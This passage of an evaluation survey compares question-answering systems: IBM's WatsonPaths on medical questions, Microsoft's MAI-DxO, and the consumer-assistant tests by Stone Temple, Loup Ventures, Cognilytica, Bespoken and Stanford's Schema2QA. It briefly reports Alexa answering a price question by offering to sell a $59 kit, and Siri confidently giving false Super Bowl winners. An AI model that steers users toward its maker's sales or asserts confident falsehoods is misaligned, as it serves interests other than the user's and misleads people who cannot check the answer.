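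Reaching this answer takes several steps. A haemoglobin level of 9 is low, so the woman has anaemia, and the normal size of her cells narrows down the type. Failing kidneys may produce too little erythropoietin, and a shortage of it causes this type of anaemia. Medical books contain all these facts, but probably no single passage combines them for a patient like this one.

Watson's method of matching a question to passages works when one passage could contain the whole answer, as for most quiz clues. But a good passage about erythropoietin deficiency may not mention diabetes or a haemoglobin level of 9. Splitting the question up, as Watson did with some *Jeopardy!* clues, doesn't solve this problem, because the smaller questions were already in the wording of those clues. With the description of the woman, the system has to work out for itself that it should ask about anaemia.

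The same difficulty arises outside medicine. Lally and colleagues mention someone who inherits property through a trust, puts the money from its sale in a retirement account and wants to know which tax forms to file.

### How WatsonPaths worked

Before building WatsonPaths, IBM's researchers asked medical experts how they solved such problems. Many drew a diagram that led from the symptoms through their likely causes to a conclusion. WatsonPaths builds a similar diagram and uses Watson to answer the small factual question behind each link.

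The paper's main worked example is a 63-year-old patient whose resting tremor began in the left hand two years ago and now affects the whole arm. The patient also has an unexpressive face and difficulty walking. The question is which part of the nervous system is most likely affected, and the options include the cerebellum, the pons and the substantia nigra. The correct answer is the substantia nigra, a small brain region that Parkinson's disease damages, but the description never mentions Parkinson's.

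WatsonPaths first extracts *factors*, the details that may matter, such as "resting tremor" and "difficulty in walking". It analyses the grammar of each sentence, looks up medical terms in a dictionary and applies rules. One rule turns a haemoglobin level of 9 into "low hemoglobin", and another detects statements that a symptom is absent. A statistical model then selects the final factors, based on descriptions that medical students had marked up by hand.

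This step already introduced many errors. On unseen patient descriptions, 71% of what the model extracted was correct, and it found 65% of the relevant information, so the rest never became a factor.

The system next sends Watson subquestions about the most promising factors, usually symptoms and abnormal test results. It chooses what to ask using a small map of medical relations, which the team called the Emerald because of its shape. The map shows, for example, that diseases cause findings and affect parts of the body. In the Parkinson's case, WatsonPaths combined four findings into one question about which disease causes them all. Watson's answers included Parkinson's disease, Huntington's disease and cerebellar disease.

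WatsonPaths also works backward from the answer options. For the substantia nigra, it can query Watson for the disease most likely to affect that region, and the answers include Parkinson's disease and diffuse Lewy body disease. Both searches reach Parkinson's, which links the symptoms to the right option.

All of this goes into a graph in which each point is a statement about the patient and each link has a weight, initially Watson's confidence in the answer that produced it. The system keeps every answer with a confidence above 1%, since a weak answer may gain support later. It also links different names for the same thing, such as "Parkinson disease" and "Parkinson's disease". *WatsonPaths*, an earlier IBM report (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2014), gives the size of the complete graph for this question as 333 points and 444 links.

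Finally, the system calculates how strongly the graph supports each option. It treats each link as an independent reason to believe the statement at its end. Suppose that resting tremor supports "Parkinson disease" with a strength of 0.8, and difficulty in walking supports it with a strength of 0.4. The statement lacks support only if both reasons fail, so its probability is:

1 − (1 − 0.8)(1 − 0.4) = 0.88

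If a statement has a probability of 0.88 and a link with a strength of 0.9 connects it to "Parkinson's disease", the probability of the second statement is 0.88 × 0.9, or 0.79. These figures are the paper's illustration. A further link of 0.7, invented here, from Parkinson's disease to the substantia nigra would give 0.79 × 0.7, or 0.55. Confidence falls with each link, so a correct answer at the end of a long chain can score lower than a wrong answer reached through one fairly strong link.

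Such a simple calculation doesn't work on real graphs because they contain loops, so WatsonPaths estimates the probabilities by random sampling. A final stage combines these estimates with those of several simpler methods, using weights learned from questions with known answers.

Treating each link as an independent reason can also be wrong. Fever is a common sign of Lyme disease, for instance, but it is weak evidence for Lyme disease because it has so many other causes. The team tried a version that reasoned from diseases to symptoms instead, but it didn't detectably improve accuracy. They expected it to help only once the rest of the system became more precise.

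### Results on 500 unseen questions

IBM collected 2,190 multiple-choice questions from two publishers of medical exam preparation material. It left out questions that required looking at an image and set aside 500 of the rest as a blind test. Each question described a patient in about a paragraph and offered an average of 5.2 possible answers.

The team compared WatsonPaths with two simpler methods. The first, a plain text search, looked up each sentence of the description in a medical library and chose the option that appeared most often in the 100 passages it found. The second, the medical version of Watson, took the whole description as a single question. The last column of the table follows from the other two columns.

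| Method | All 500 questions | 156 questions asking for a diagnosis | The other 344 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | 30.6% | 41.0% | 25.9% |
| Watson | 42.0% | 53.8% | 36.6% |
| WatsonPaths | 48.0% | 64.1% | 40.7% |

Random guessing would get about 19.8% of the 500 questions right. WatsonPaths' lead over Watson was statistically significant on both the full test and the diagnosis questions.

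WatsonPaths answered 30 more questions correctly than Watson did. Diagnosis questions accounted for 16 of those 30, though they made up less than a third of the test. On the other 344 questions, WatsonPaths led by only 14, and some of that lead may be luck. Lally and colleagues observe that most questions that don't ask for a diagnosis still require one along the way, as in the Parkinson's case. WatsonPaths therefore seems to have helped less with questions that needed an extra step, as one would expect if each step adds another chance of error.

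Multiple choice also raises the scores above what they would be on open questions. If a system can answer a share *k* of the questions and picks at random on the rest, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*) × 0.198. By this formula, Watson could answer about 28% of the questions without guessing, and WatsonPaths about 35%. Real systems don't divide questions so neatly into those they can answer and those they can't, but the estimate suggests how much harder these questions were than those in Doctor's Dilemma, where Watson got about half right with no options to choose from.

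As with the *Jeopardy!* tests, IBM was evaluating its own system. The WatsonPaths paper cites a review of 162 medical decision-support systems, which found that systems succeeded in trials more often when their developers had done the evaluation. The paper also describes a 1970s system that diagnosed abdominal pain about as well as experienced doctors at the Leeds hospital where its developers worked, but did not adapt well to other hospitals.

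### Whether the confidence estimates helped

A doctor who sees a suggested diagnosis needs to know how much to trust it, so Lally and colleagues also reported a *confidence-weighted score* (CWS). To calculate it, they sorted a system's answers from most to least confident, worked out the share of right answers down to each rank, and took the average:

CWS = (1/*n*) × the sum, for *i* from 1 to *n*, of (number correct in the first *i* ranks)/*i*

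Here *n* is the number of questions. Suppose a system answers four questions and gets three right. If the wrong answer is the one with the third-highest confidence, the score is:

(1/1 + 2/2 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 4 = 0.85

If the system is most confident in its wrong answer, the score is much lower:

(0/1 + 1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 4 = 0.48

Accuracy is 75% in both cases. A confident mistake is so damaging because it lowers the share of right answers at every rank from the top down.

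On all 500 questions, text search scored 42.9%, Watson 59.8% and WatsonPaths 67.5%. On the diagnosis questions, they scored 52.1%, 75.3% and 81.8%, but the difference between Watson and WatsonPaths on these questions was not statistically significant. These scores are not the percentages of questions that each system answered correctly.

A more accurate system also tends to get a higher CWS even if its confidence estimates are no better. The expected score is the accuracy, *a*, if the estimates are useless, and approximately *a*(1 − ln *a*) if they are perfect, where ln is the natural logarithm. On the full test, this range was about 42% to 78% for Watson, and its actual score was 49% of the way up. The range for WatsonPaths was 48% to 83%, and its score was 55% of the way up. On the diagnosis questions, Watson was slightly further up its range than WatsonPaths (64% against 62%), so WatsonPaths'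 higher score there came from getting more answers right, with no sign that its confidence estimates were better.

### The remaining failures

WatsonPaths still got 260 of the 500 questions wrong. Lally and colleagues discuss several weaknesses in the two systems but do not count the errors each weakness caused.

Irrelevant detail was mainly a problem for Watson, which treated all the text in a question as potentially relevant. Unimportant sentences could therefore lower the score of the right answer. WatsonPaths was less vulnerable because it generated separate questions about sentences, individual factors and combinations of factors. A detail unrelated to the illness was unlikely to start a chain of inference that reached one of the answer options.

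But exam questions contain much less irrelevant text than medical records. The clinician's slides on NIST's website describe records in which doctors had repeatedly pasted the same information, used inconsistent abbreviations and left contradictory lists of a patient's problems. A good score on edited exam questions is weak evidence that a system could find the important facts in such a record.

WatsonPaths also treated every statement as either true or false. It could represent "the patient has a resting tremor", but it had no good way to reason about the tremor as an event that began in one hand and spread over two years. Lally and colleagues write that reasoning explicitly about events and how they relate would need a major extension. They were not convinced that doing well on questions from the US medical licensing exam required reasoning about time. Such reasoning probably matters more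 for real patients, and the clinician's slides list changes in symptoms over time among the things Watson still needed to handle.

The researchers thought the most important limit was the quality of Watson's answers to the subquestions, because more sophisticated inference helps little if the links in the graph are wrong. They had no large answer key for the subquestions, so they trained Watson's confidence estimates on 1,039 Doctor's Dilemma questions. Each of those has a single best answer, even though a subquestion such as "What causes hypertension?" has many. The researchers expected the biggest further gains to come from improving Watson itself.

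Lally and colleagues also describe a teaching tool, under development with the Cleveland Clinic's medical school, that would let students correct the system by rejecting a factor, judging the evidence for a link or adding a statement of their own. The published scores come from the fully automatic version.

### Medical reasoning in 2026

According to the trade magazine Medical Economics, language-model systems have performed strongly on medical licensing exams, and researchers have moved on to tests that resemble a consultation. Exam questions supply the relevant facts, which a doctor in a consultation has to discover by deciding what to ask and which tests to order.

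Microsoft built the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) for this task and published a study of it in *Science* on 22 October 2026. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system coordinates a simulated panel of medical experts. It chooses questions about the patient's history, decides what is significant in the physical examination, and orders tests. It then considers the results and orders more tests if necessary. Throughout the process, it revises its list of possible diagnoses.

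The main test used 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of them correctly, according to the Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). General physicians diagnosed 36% correctly when they could use textbooks and search the internet, and 22% without these aids. On a second set of cases, from US emergency admissions, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

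The physicians' scores depended a good deal on the rules. Microsoft's first report on MAI-DxO, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, June 2025), gave the system a best score of 85%, more than four times the physicians' score. Those 21 physicians, all generalists, could not use search engines or textbooks or consult colleagues (The Stack, *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*). In the 2026 figures, allowing reference materials reduces MAI-DxO's advantage from nearly four times the physicians' score to 2.3 times. The comparison also leaves out specialists, and 박 cites TechCrunch's objection that hospitals would normally give cases this hard to specialists or a team.

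The journal publishes its cases, so the language models inside MAI-DxO may have been trained on some of them. The emergency cases help check for this, because hospital data are less likely to be on the public web, and MAI-DxO scored only three points lower on them. The emergency cases are also closer to ordinary medical work, and the physicians did better on them.

MAI-DxO's 83% is not directly comparable with WatsonPaths' 64.1% on diagnosis questions, because the two systems faced different cases and MAI-DxO had to request information that WatsonPaths received at the start. Even so, MAI-DxO's result goes well beyond anything IBM demonstrated with Watson. MAI-DxO's cases were simulations, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that they did not show how patients would fare. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth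 Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

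## Fixed lists of questions put to Siri, Google Assistant and Alexa

Anyone with a phone or a smart speaker could test the consumer assistants on their own questions, which outsiders could not do with Watson. Two American companies ran such tests on a large scale before language models replaced these products. Stone Temple, a marketing firm later part of the consultancy Perficient, asked each assistant about 5,000 factual questions a year from 2017 to 2019. Loup Ventures, an investment firm, used a list of 800 questions and commands. In 2018 Siri got 79% right in one of Loup's tests and about a third right in Stone Temple's.

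### Stone Temple's 5,000 factual questions

The 2017 test covered "everyday factual knowledge", according to Perficient's *Rating the Smarts of the Digital Personal Assistants in 2017* (2017). The testers put the same list of questions to Siri, Cortana, Alexa on an Amazon Echo, Google Assistant on a Google Home speaker and, for comparison, Google's ordinary search engine. They left out actions such as booking a restaurant or ordering flowers.

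Perficient's *Rating the Smarts of the Digital Personal Assistants in 2018* (2018) sets out the scoring rules. An assistant *attempted* a question if it acted as though it had understood and made an overt effort to respond. "Sorry, I don't know that" was not an attempt. The testers also did not count replies to misheard questions as attempts, because they wanted to measure knowledge, not speech recognition. An attempt was *fully and correctly answered* only if it gave the user everything they had asked for, with nothing left to work out. For example, giving Abraham Lincoln's date of birth when asked how old he was did not count as a full and correct answer.

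The share of questions attempted is therefore what IBM called percent answered, and the share of attempts answered fully and correctly is a strict form of precision. The last column of the table is the product of these two shares, which is the share of all questions answered fully and correctly.

| 2017 test | Attempted | Fully correct, out of attempts | Fully correct, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
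| Google search | 74.3% | 97.4% | 72.4% |
| Google Assistant (Google Home) | 68.1% | 90.6% | 61.7% |
| Cortana | 56.5% | 81.9% | 46.3% |
| Alexa (Echo) | 20.7% | 87.0% | 18.0% |
| Siri | 21.7% | 62.2% | 13.5% |

The top row supplies the share attempted, which Google left out when it quoted the 97.4% in 2018.

Alexa was nearly as precise as Google Assistant but attempted less than a third as many questions. Perficient attributes Alexa's and Siri's low totals to their lack of a full crawl of the web. Google and Microsoft each ran a search engine, so their assistants could read out a passage from a web page when no database held the answer.

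In 2018 every assistant attempted more of the questions. The share Alexa attempted rose the most, from 19.8% to 53.0%. Cortana attempted 64.5% and got 92.1% of those right, or 59% of the whole list. The testers also tried Google Assistant on a phone for the first time. According to Statista's *Smart Assistants Are Getting Smarter*, it attempted 77.2% and got just over 95% of those right, or about 73% of the list.

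### The fall in accuracy in 2019

The 2019 test used 4,999 questions and seven devices. Enge (2019), in *Rating the Smarts of the Digital Personal Assistants in 2019*, reports that every assistant from the previous year's test had become less accurate on the questions it attempted. Marketing Dive gives the 2019 figures as 89% for Google Assistant on a phone, 79% for Alexa, 70% for Siri and 53% for Cortana. PhoneArena's *Latest test reveals the top virtual digital assistant* puts Alexa at 67%. That is probably the score of the Echo Show, Amazon's speaker with a screen, because Enge ranks Alexa second and 67% would put it below Siri.

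Cortana's attempting more questions cannot fully explain its fall in accuracy, as Search Engine Land's *Voice assistant study* suggested it might. An assistant that stops declining hard questions tends to lose precision, but Cortana also fully answered less of the whole list. It fully answered 59% in 2018. In 2019 its precision was 53%, so it could have fully answered at most 53% of the list, even if it had attempted every question. Siri attempted the same share of questions in both years, so extra attempts do not explain its decline.

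Enge also found that Cortana and the phone version of Google Assistant were using fewer featured snippets, and took this as a sign that search engines were experimenting with other sources. The two assistants may have lost some good answers as a result. Alternatively, the test may have become harder. All four assistants got worse in the same year even though unrelated companies built them, which is a reason to suspect a change in the questions or the grading. The number of questions had changed, so the list was not the same, and Enge does not describe any check that the graders were as strict as before.

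### What the errors looked like

Few of the failures were false statements. *Apple’s Siri Leads in Answers That Are ‘Simply Wrong’* (Ausick) reports that 38% of Siri's attempts in 2017 were not full and correct answers, but that Siri was "simply wrong" only about 3% of the time. CIO Dive puts the 2018 error rates at more than 3% for Siri and Alexa and less than 1% for Cortana and Google Assistant. The other failures included partial answers, jokes, and replies to questions with more than one meaning, such as "How fast does a jaguar go?"

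Many replies were about the right subject but did not answer the question. When the testers asked who voiced Darth Vader, Siri listed films he appears in. A request for Louis Armstrong's awards produced a link to a film about him. Cortana responded to "Is Joe Biden divorced?" with something about his daughter-in-law, and to a question about sales tax in California with general facts about the state. In each case the assistant seems to have identified the person or place but missed what the testers wanted to know about it.

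Enge writes that more than a third of the wrong answers from Siri and Alexa came from obscure or badly formed queries, such as "What movies do The Rushmore, New York appear in?" A wrong answer to that question reveals little about an assistant's knowledge, though people do type and say such things, which is a reason to include them.

### Loup Ventures' 800 questions and commands

Loup wanted to know how useful the assistants were, not only how much they knew. Loup Ventures' *Annual Digital Assistant IQ Test*, which covers the phone test of July 2018, divides the 800 requests into five categories and gives an example of each:

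- Local, such as finding a coffee shop close by
- Commerce, such as reordering paper towels
- Navigation, such as getting uptown by bus
- Information, such as which team the Twins, a baseball side, are playing that night
- Command, such as setting a reminder to phone someone in the afternoon

The testers recorded whether each assistant understood the request and whether it responded correctly. By then, the assistants rarely misunderstood requests. Google Assistant understood all 800, and Siri misunderstood 11. Nearly all the misunderstandings involved proper nouns, often the names of local towns or restaurants.

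In Loup's July 2018 test, Google Assistant responded correctly to 85.5% of the requests, Siri to 78.5%, Alexa to 61.4% and Cortana to 52.4%. Loup dropped Cortana from its August 2019 test, and VentureBeat (2019) reports the scores.

| August 2019 test | Google Assistant | Siri | Alexa |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 800 requests | 92.9% | 83.1% | 79.8% |
| Information | 96% | 76% | 93% |
| Commerce | 92% | 68% | 71% |
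| Command | 86% | 93% | 69% |

Siri came second overall because it was good at controlling the phone. On information questions it was 17 points behind Alexa, so the total would have misled a reader who wanted an assistant for answering questions.

Loup tested smart speakers separately, and the device made a large difference. Siri answered only 52.3% of questions correctly on Apple's HomePod speaker in February 2018, but 78.5% on an iPhone five months later. By the next speaker test, in December, Siri had reached 75% on the HomePod, mostly because Apple had allowed it to handle more kinds of request there. It still answered many questions with "I can't get the answer to that on HomePod", according to Loup Ventures' *Annual Smart Speaker IQ Test*.

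In the same test, one of Alexa's answers suited Amazon better than the user. When the testers asked how much a manicure would cost, Google Assistant said that a basic one averaged about $20, while Alexa offered to sell them an electric manicure kit for $59.

Loup's scores rose every year, but the firm also changed its questions between rounds to keep up with what assistants could do. It says the changes lowered some scores for navigation and commerce. New questions about newly added features could have raised others. The improvement is therefore hard to measure exactly, although Alexa's 18-point gain in one year is probably too large to come from the new questions alone.

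### Why Siri scored 79% in one test and a third in the other

A careless reader of the 2018 results might think that the two tests agreed about Siri. Loup's figure was 79%, and Stone Temple found about 80% of Siri's answers to be full and correct. But Stone Temple's 80% covers only the 40.7% of questions that Siri attempted. The share of the whole list that Siri answered fully and correctly was:

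0.407 × 0.80 = 0.33, or 33%

Loup's 78.5% is a share of all 800 requests, so the comparable figure from Stone Temple is 33%. Sampling error can't explain the gap of about 46 points, because the usual margin of error is about three points for Loup's score and little more than one for Stone Temple's.

Loup's list included commands and local requests, and Siri was good at both. MacRumors' *Siri on iOS Answered 78.5% of Queries Correctly in Latest Test* (2018) reports scores of 90% for commands, 87% for local requests, 83% for navigation, 70% for information and 60% for commerce. The information category is the closest to Stone Temple's list, and using it alone lowers Loup's figure from 78.5% to 70%, which closes less than a fifth of the gap. The average of the five category scores is almost the same as the overall score, so the categories were probably about equal in size, with some 160 questions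 each. With that many questions, the 70% has a margin of error of about seven points, so it is still far above 33%.

Most of the gap must therefore come from which factual questions the testers asked and how they graded the replies. Loup's example of an information question is about a baseball fixture, which a company can look up in a sports database. Stone Temple's list included "How to make sand?" and "Compare tiger and cheetah", which don't fit any database relation. Google Assistant also scored 20 points lower on Stone Temple's list (73%) than on Loup's information questions (93%), but it could often fall back on a passage from the web. Siri did this less often and scored 37 points lower.

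Differences in grading may explain some of the rest. Stone Temple did not count an ordinary page of search results as an attempt to answer. Loup says that other assistants tend to offer a list of links where Google Assistant reads out an answer, but doesn't explain how it scored those lists. If it sometimes accepted them, Siri would have gained the most.

The same calculation for 2017 gives an even lower result:

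0.217 × 0.622 = 0.135, or 13.5%

Siri scored 66.1% in Loup's phone test of April 2017, nearly 53 points above Stone Temple's figure for that year, but Stone Temple's figure is uncertain. Perficient's 2018 report gives the share of questions that Siri attempted in 2017 as 31.4% instead of 21.7%, without explaining the change. Marketing Dive later put Siri's accuracy on its 2017 attempts at more than 80% instead of 62.2%. The revised figures imply that Siri fully answered at least 25% of the list in 2017 and gained at most about eight points by 2018, compared with 19 points under the original figures.

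The two firms' lists produced similar results for Cortana. Both firms tested it in 2018 on the same speaker, the Harman Kardon Invoke, and it fully answered 59% of Stone Temple's questions and 63% of Loup's. Siri's scores were much further apart because it was strong on the phone's own functions and a limited set of facts, and weak on everything else.

### What the lists missed

Nearly all the example questions the two firms published ask for one fact or one action, so a high score is weak evidence of how well an assistant answers complex or inferential questions. Loup itself warned that the assistants "are not generally intelligent" in spite of scores approaching 100%, as quoted in Cult of Mac's *Siri gets smarter, but still can’t keep up with Google Assistant*.

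The research firm Cognilytica tested reasoning directly, with a list of 120 questions described in TechTarget's *Full benefits of voice assistant tech yet to be realized*. One was "Should I put a wool sweater in the dryer?" In another, the assistant was told that Paul had tried to call George without success and had to say who wasn't successful. In 2019 Alexa gave an adequate response to 34.7% of the questions, Google to 34.0%, Cortana to 31.9% and Siri to 24.3%. Alexa's lead over Google amounts to about one question. Google Assistant, Siri and Alexa scored 45 to 60 percentage points lower than in Loup's test the same year, and Google Assistant did not have the clear lead it had on factual questions.

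Even with ordinary questions, results can differ widely from one list to another. Forrester's *Voice Assistants Cannot Answer All Your Questions* tested the four main assistants on 180 commercial questions, such as which waterproof mascara is best, and together they answered only 35%. Fortune (2017) reported a test of about 3,000 questions in which Google's assistant was six times as likely as Alexa to answer correctly. On Stone Temple's list for the same year, it was 3.4 times as likely.

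Neither Stone Temple nor Loup published its full list with its results, so nobody else could repeat the test or judge whether the questions were typical. In comments on the 2017 report, readers asked for the 5,000 questions but did not get a link. Secrecy does prevent companies from preparing for the test. Cognilytica's analysts noticed that Alexa failed one of their questions at first but began to answer it perfectly after they had asked it several times. Amazon had recently introduced a system that sent failed questions to its staff to fix. An improvement of that kind helps anyone who asks the same question but is little evidence that the assistant will answer other questions correctly.

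The grading depended on judgement as well. Whether a reply about play sand answers "How to make sand?" depends on what the grader thinks the user wanted. Neither firm reports having a second person grade the same replies, which would have shown how often two people disagreed. Nor did either give its list to human beings, as one of Stone Temple's readers proposed, so there is no equivalent of the human records that IBM had for *Jeopardy!*

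All the testers also had a business interest in the subject. Enge discloses that Perficient had built Alexa and Google Assistant apps for clients. Loup states that it writes about areas it invests in and may write about companies in its portfolio. These disclosures don't show that anyone favoured a product. Google Assistant came first in both firms' tests, a result that is more credible because the firms had different interests and used different questions. Siri's place is less certain, since Loup put it second in 2018 and Stone Temple put it last for the share of questions attempted.

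### Tests since 2019

Neither firm appears to have repeated its list after 2019. The closest thing to a successor was a 2020 test by Bespoken, which sells testing for voice apps. *Google Assistant Beats Alexa and Siri at Answering Complex Questions* (2020) describes how Bespoken used a robot with a synthetic voice to question an Amazon Echo Show 5, an iPad Mini and a Google Nest Home Hub. According to Kelvie in *Understanding is Crucial for Voice and AI*, the robot asked nearly 1,000 questions from ComQA, a research dataset. Because the questions came from a dataset and Bespoken released its workflow as open-source software, other people could check the test more easily than Stone Temple's or Loup's.

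WTOP's *How does Google Assistant compare to Siri* (2021) gives the scores. The complex questions involved comparisons, several linked facts or reasoning about time.

| Bespoken, 2020 | Simple questions | Complex questions |
|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant | 76.6% | 70.2% |
| Alexa | 56.3% | 55.1% |
| Siri | 47.3% | 41.3% |

The assistants scored only one to six points lower on complex questions than on simple ones, a much smaller drop than Cognilytica's results would suggest. One reason may be that some of the complex questions required no reasoning. Kelvie gives the example "What is the least populated county in the state of Georgia?", which a web page may well answer directly.

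Bespoken said it planned to repeat the test regularly, but no later edition seems to have appeared. Most later comparisons were informal. The Loop's *The 2020 voice assistant battle* (2020) commented on a side-by-side comparison with few questions, and called for a large open-source list that any company's team could use. Nobody can now put the old lists to all the original products, because Microsoft has retired Cortana and Google is removing Google Assistant from phones. If Stone Temple or Loup released their questions, putting them to Gemini, Alexa+ and Siri AI would still show how much the new assistants have improved.

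### Had the technology reached its limit?

Enge concluded from the 2019 results that the technology "may be reaching" its peak and that the next big improvement would probably need a new approach. A one-year fall on one list was thin evidence for this, and only two months earlier Loup had found improvements in all three assistants it tested.

The prediction nevertheless turned out well. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Apple all later replaced their assistants with systems built on language models, and such models now answer around 95% of recent *Jeopardy!* clues in Noever and McKee's test. The assistants had been limited by their methods, and better ones soon followed. Search Engine Land had suggested in 2019 that Google might have found the new approach in BERT, an early language model that helped its search engine understand conversational queries.

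In an interview with MIT Technology Review from about the same time, a researcher argued that virtual assistants were doomed without a new approach, because statistical methods only find regularities in language. The researcher gave the example of predictive text, which guesses the next word and is "just counting words and numbers". Language models also learn by predicting the next word, but on a much larger scale.

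### Were wrong answers obvious to the user?

Enge also concluded that basically all the errors were obvious, so users would know they had received a wrong answer. None of the wrong answers was one a user might well believe, such as that an inch is 2.7 centimetres (it is 2.54). Many replies were plainly about something else, which fits this conclusion. But the graders knew the correct answers, which people usually don't when they ask a question.

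In one of the report's examples, from 5 October 2019, testers asked when the Boston Bruins, an ice hockey team, had last won the Stanley Cup. The correct answer was 2011. Siri instead gave the last game the Bruins had won in a Stanley Cup series and said the series was tied at three games each, although St. Louis had won the deciding game on 12 June. A hockey fan would have noticed the mistake, but someone who didn't follow the sport could have thought the final was still going on.

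By 2025 Siri's errors were much harder to spot. The blogger Paul Kafasis asked it who had won each of the 58 Super Bowls, the championship games of American football, played by then. It got 20 right, or 34%, according to MacRumors' *Siri Gives Eagles 33 False Super Bowl Wins in Basic Knowledge Test* (2025), and wrongly credited the Philadelphia Eagles with 33 wins. At one point it got 15 games in a row wrong, according to Kafasis, quoted in *Siri Super Bowl Regression* (2025), and it offered to search the web or use ChatGPT for only one game.

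The Eagles had won the Super Bowl once, so a person who asked about a single game would have had no reason to doubt the answer. The pattern became obvious only because Kafasis asked about every game. The test covered only one subject, so it can't be compared directly with Stone Temple's 5,000 questions. Still, Siri left most of Stone Temple's questions unanswered in 2018, but in 2025 it answered almost every question about the Super Bowl and was usually wrong.

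The facts were easy to find. Daring Fireball's *Siri Is Super Dumb and Getting Dumber* (2025) tried a few of the same questions on ChatGPT, Google and the search engines Kagi and DuckDuckGo, and all four answered every question correctly.

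## Controlled comparisons on questions with several conditions

Two academic studies tested how well the assistants answered questions with several conditions, which the tests by Stone Temple and Loup Ventures showed little about. One study used hundreds of questions about restaurants, and the other used ten about films.

### Why popular requests are easier than they look

The meaning of a *compositional* question comes from parts that people can combine freely, such as filters ("Italian"), comparisons ("at least 4 stars"), counts ("more than 100 reviews") and superlatives ("the closest"). To answer such questions reliably, a system has to parse them, which means working out what each part refers to and how the parts fit together.

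Popular requests need much less interpretation. If someone asks for a good pizza place nearby, an assistant can recognise a restaurant request and search for "pizza". It doesn't need to interpret "good" or "nearby", because by default it searches locally and lists the best-rated results first.

*Schema2QA* (Xu, Campagna and colleagues, 2020) reports that commercial assistants learned from real requests that people had labelled by hand. Outside companies that added their own features to an assistant had only an intent classifier, which sorts each request into one of a fixed set of types.

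Labelling real requests works well for common questions, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly as questions include more conditions. The restaurant database in the Stanford study had 25 properties, such as cuisine and rating. That makes 300 possible pairs and 2,300 sets of three, before counting variations in the numbers or wording. Most of these combinations are rare, so a collection of real requests will contain few or no examples of them.

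A system that hasn't parsed a question may fail when a single word changes. *Broccoli* (Bast, Bäurle and colleagues, 2012) gives an example from Wolfram Alpha, a commercial service that computes answers from its own data. The service worked perfectly when asked which cities in China have more than 10 million inhabitants, but not when "less" replaced "more" or "Asia" replaced "China".

### One restaurant question, part by part

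Suppose someone asks, "What is the closest Italian restaurant with at least 4 stars and more than 100 reviews?" These five invented restaurants are in the area:

| Restaurant | Cuisine | Stars | Reviews | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's | Italian | 3.6 | 410 | 0.2 km |
| Bella | Italian | 4.7 | 12 | 0.3 km |
| Chez Cora | French | 4.5 | 230 | 0.4 km |
| Dino's | Italian | 4.3 | 180 | 0.9 km |
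| Enzo's | Italian | 4.8 | 650 | 2.5 km |

The assistant has to apply three filters, get the direction of both comparisons right, and understand that "closest" means sorting by distance and taking the first result. It also has to filter before it sorts. Only Dino's and Enzo's meet all three conditions, and Dino's is closer. Each of the following mistakes gives a different result:

| Mistake | Answer |
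|---|---|
| Ignoring the star rating | Anna's |
| Ignoring the number of reviews | Bella |
| Ignoring the cuisine | Chez Cora |
| Sorting by stars instead of distance | Enzo's |
| Picking the closest restaurant first and then applying the filters | No result |

Only the last mistake looks like a failure. Anna's is an Italian restaurant 200 metres away with hundreds of reviews, so the user has no reason to doubt the answer unless the assistant mentions its 3.6-star rating.

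Errors also compound as a question adds conditions. If an assistant handles each of the three filters and the superlative correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all four right only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

But a mistake doesn't always change the answer. If Anna's had 4.2 stars, it would be the correct answer, and an assistant that ignored star ratings would still give it. A tester who saw only the answer would give the assistant full credit.

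### Stanford's restaurant questions

Xu and colleagues at Stanford University built Schema2QA to show that a system could learn to parse compositional questions without many real requests. Their software combined about 800 general sentence templates with short descriptions of each property in a database. For restaurants, it generated 270,081 questions, each paired with the correct database query, and paid online workers reworded several thousand of them. A program that included the early language model BERT then learned to translate questions into queries.

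For the first test, the team showed online workers the list of properties and a few example questions, and asked each worker to write five questions that used one or two properties. The workers saw none of the training questions. Of the 524 restaurant questions in the test, 200 used one property, 245 used two and 79 used three or more. Every mention of a property counted, so "rating between 2 and 4" counted as two.

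For the second test, workers could ask anything about restaurants and did not see the list of properties. The team collected 300 questions and removed the 131 that could not be answered from its database fields, which left 169.

| | Test 1: writers saw the properties | Test 2: writers did not |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 524 | 169 |
| Share with three or more properties | 15% | 31% |
| Siri | 51.3% | about 67% |
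| Google Assistant | 42.2% | about 60% |
| Alexa | 40.6% | about 45% |
| Schema2QA | 69.7% | 59.8% |

The margin of error in the first test is about four percentage points either way. Siri's lead over Google Assistant and Alexa is too large to be luck, but those two scored almost the same. In the second test, Siri's lead over Schema2QA is 12 questions, which could easily be due to chance.

Schema2QA did worse on questions with more properties. Averaged over restaurants and four other subjects, it got 78.6% right with one property, 69.3% with two and 45.0% with three or more. This is roughly the decline expected if errors accumulated with an equal chance of a mistake on each property, which would give 62% with two and 49% with three. Xu and colleagues do not break down the commercial assistants' scores by number of properties.

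#### Two ways of judging an answer

The scores in the table use different measures of accuracy. The team scored Schema2QA on *query accuracy*, which counts a question as right only if the program wrote exactly the correct database query. The commercial assistants don't show their queries, so the team scored them on *answer accuracy*, checking by hand whether the results matched the question.

Answer accuracy includes answers that are right by chance, as when the assistant ignored star ratings but still recommended Anna's. Xu and colleagues therefore call it an upper bound on query accuracy. Siri's 51.3% includes an unknown number of questions that it answered correctly despite ignoring or misinterpreting a condition.

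Query accuracy is lenient in a different way, because it assumes that the database contains the right data. A commercial assistant that understood a question but had no record of a restaurant's opening hours would still fail. Schema2QA also had an advantage because every question was about restaurants and used properties it had been trained on, whereas the assistants had to handle any subject. Schema2QA's developers ran the comparison themselves.

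The size of Schema2QA's lead is therefore uncertain. The finding about the commercial assistants is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the research system. The best of them correctly answered only about half of 524 questions about an everyday subject, even counting answers that were right by luck.

#### Why the assistants did better in the second test

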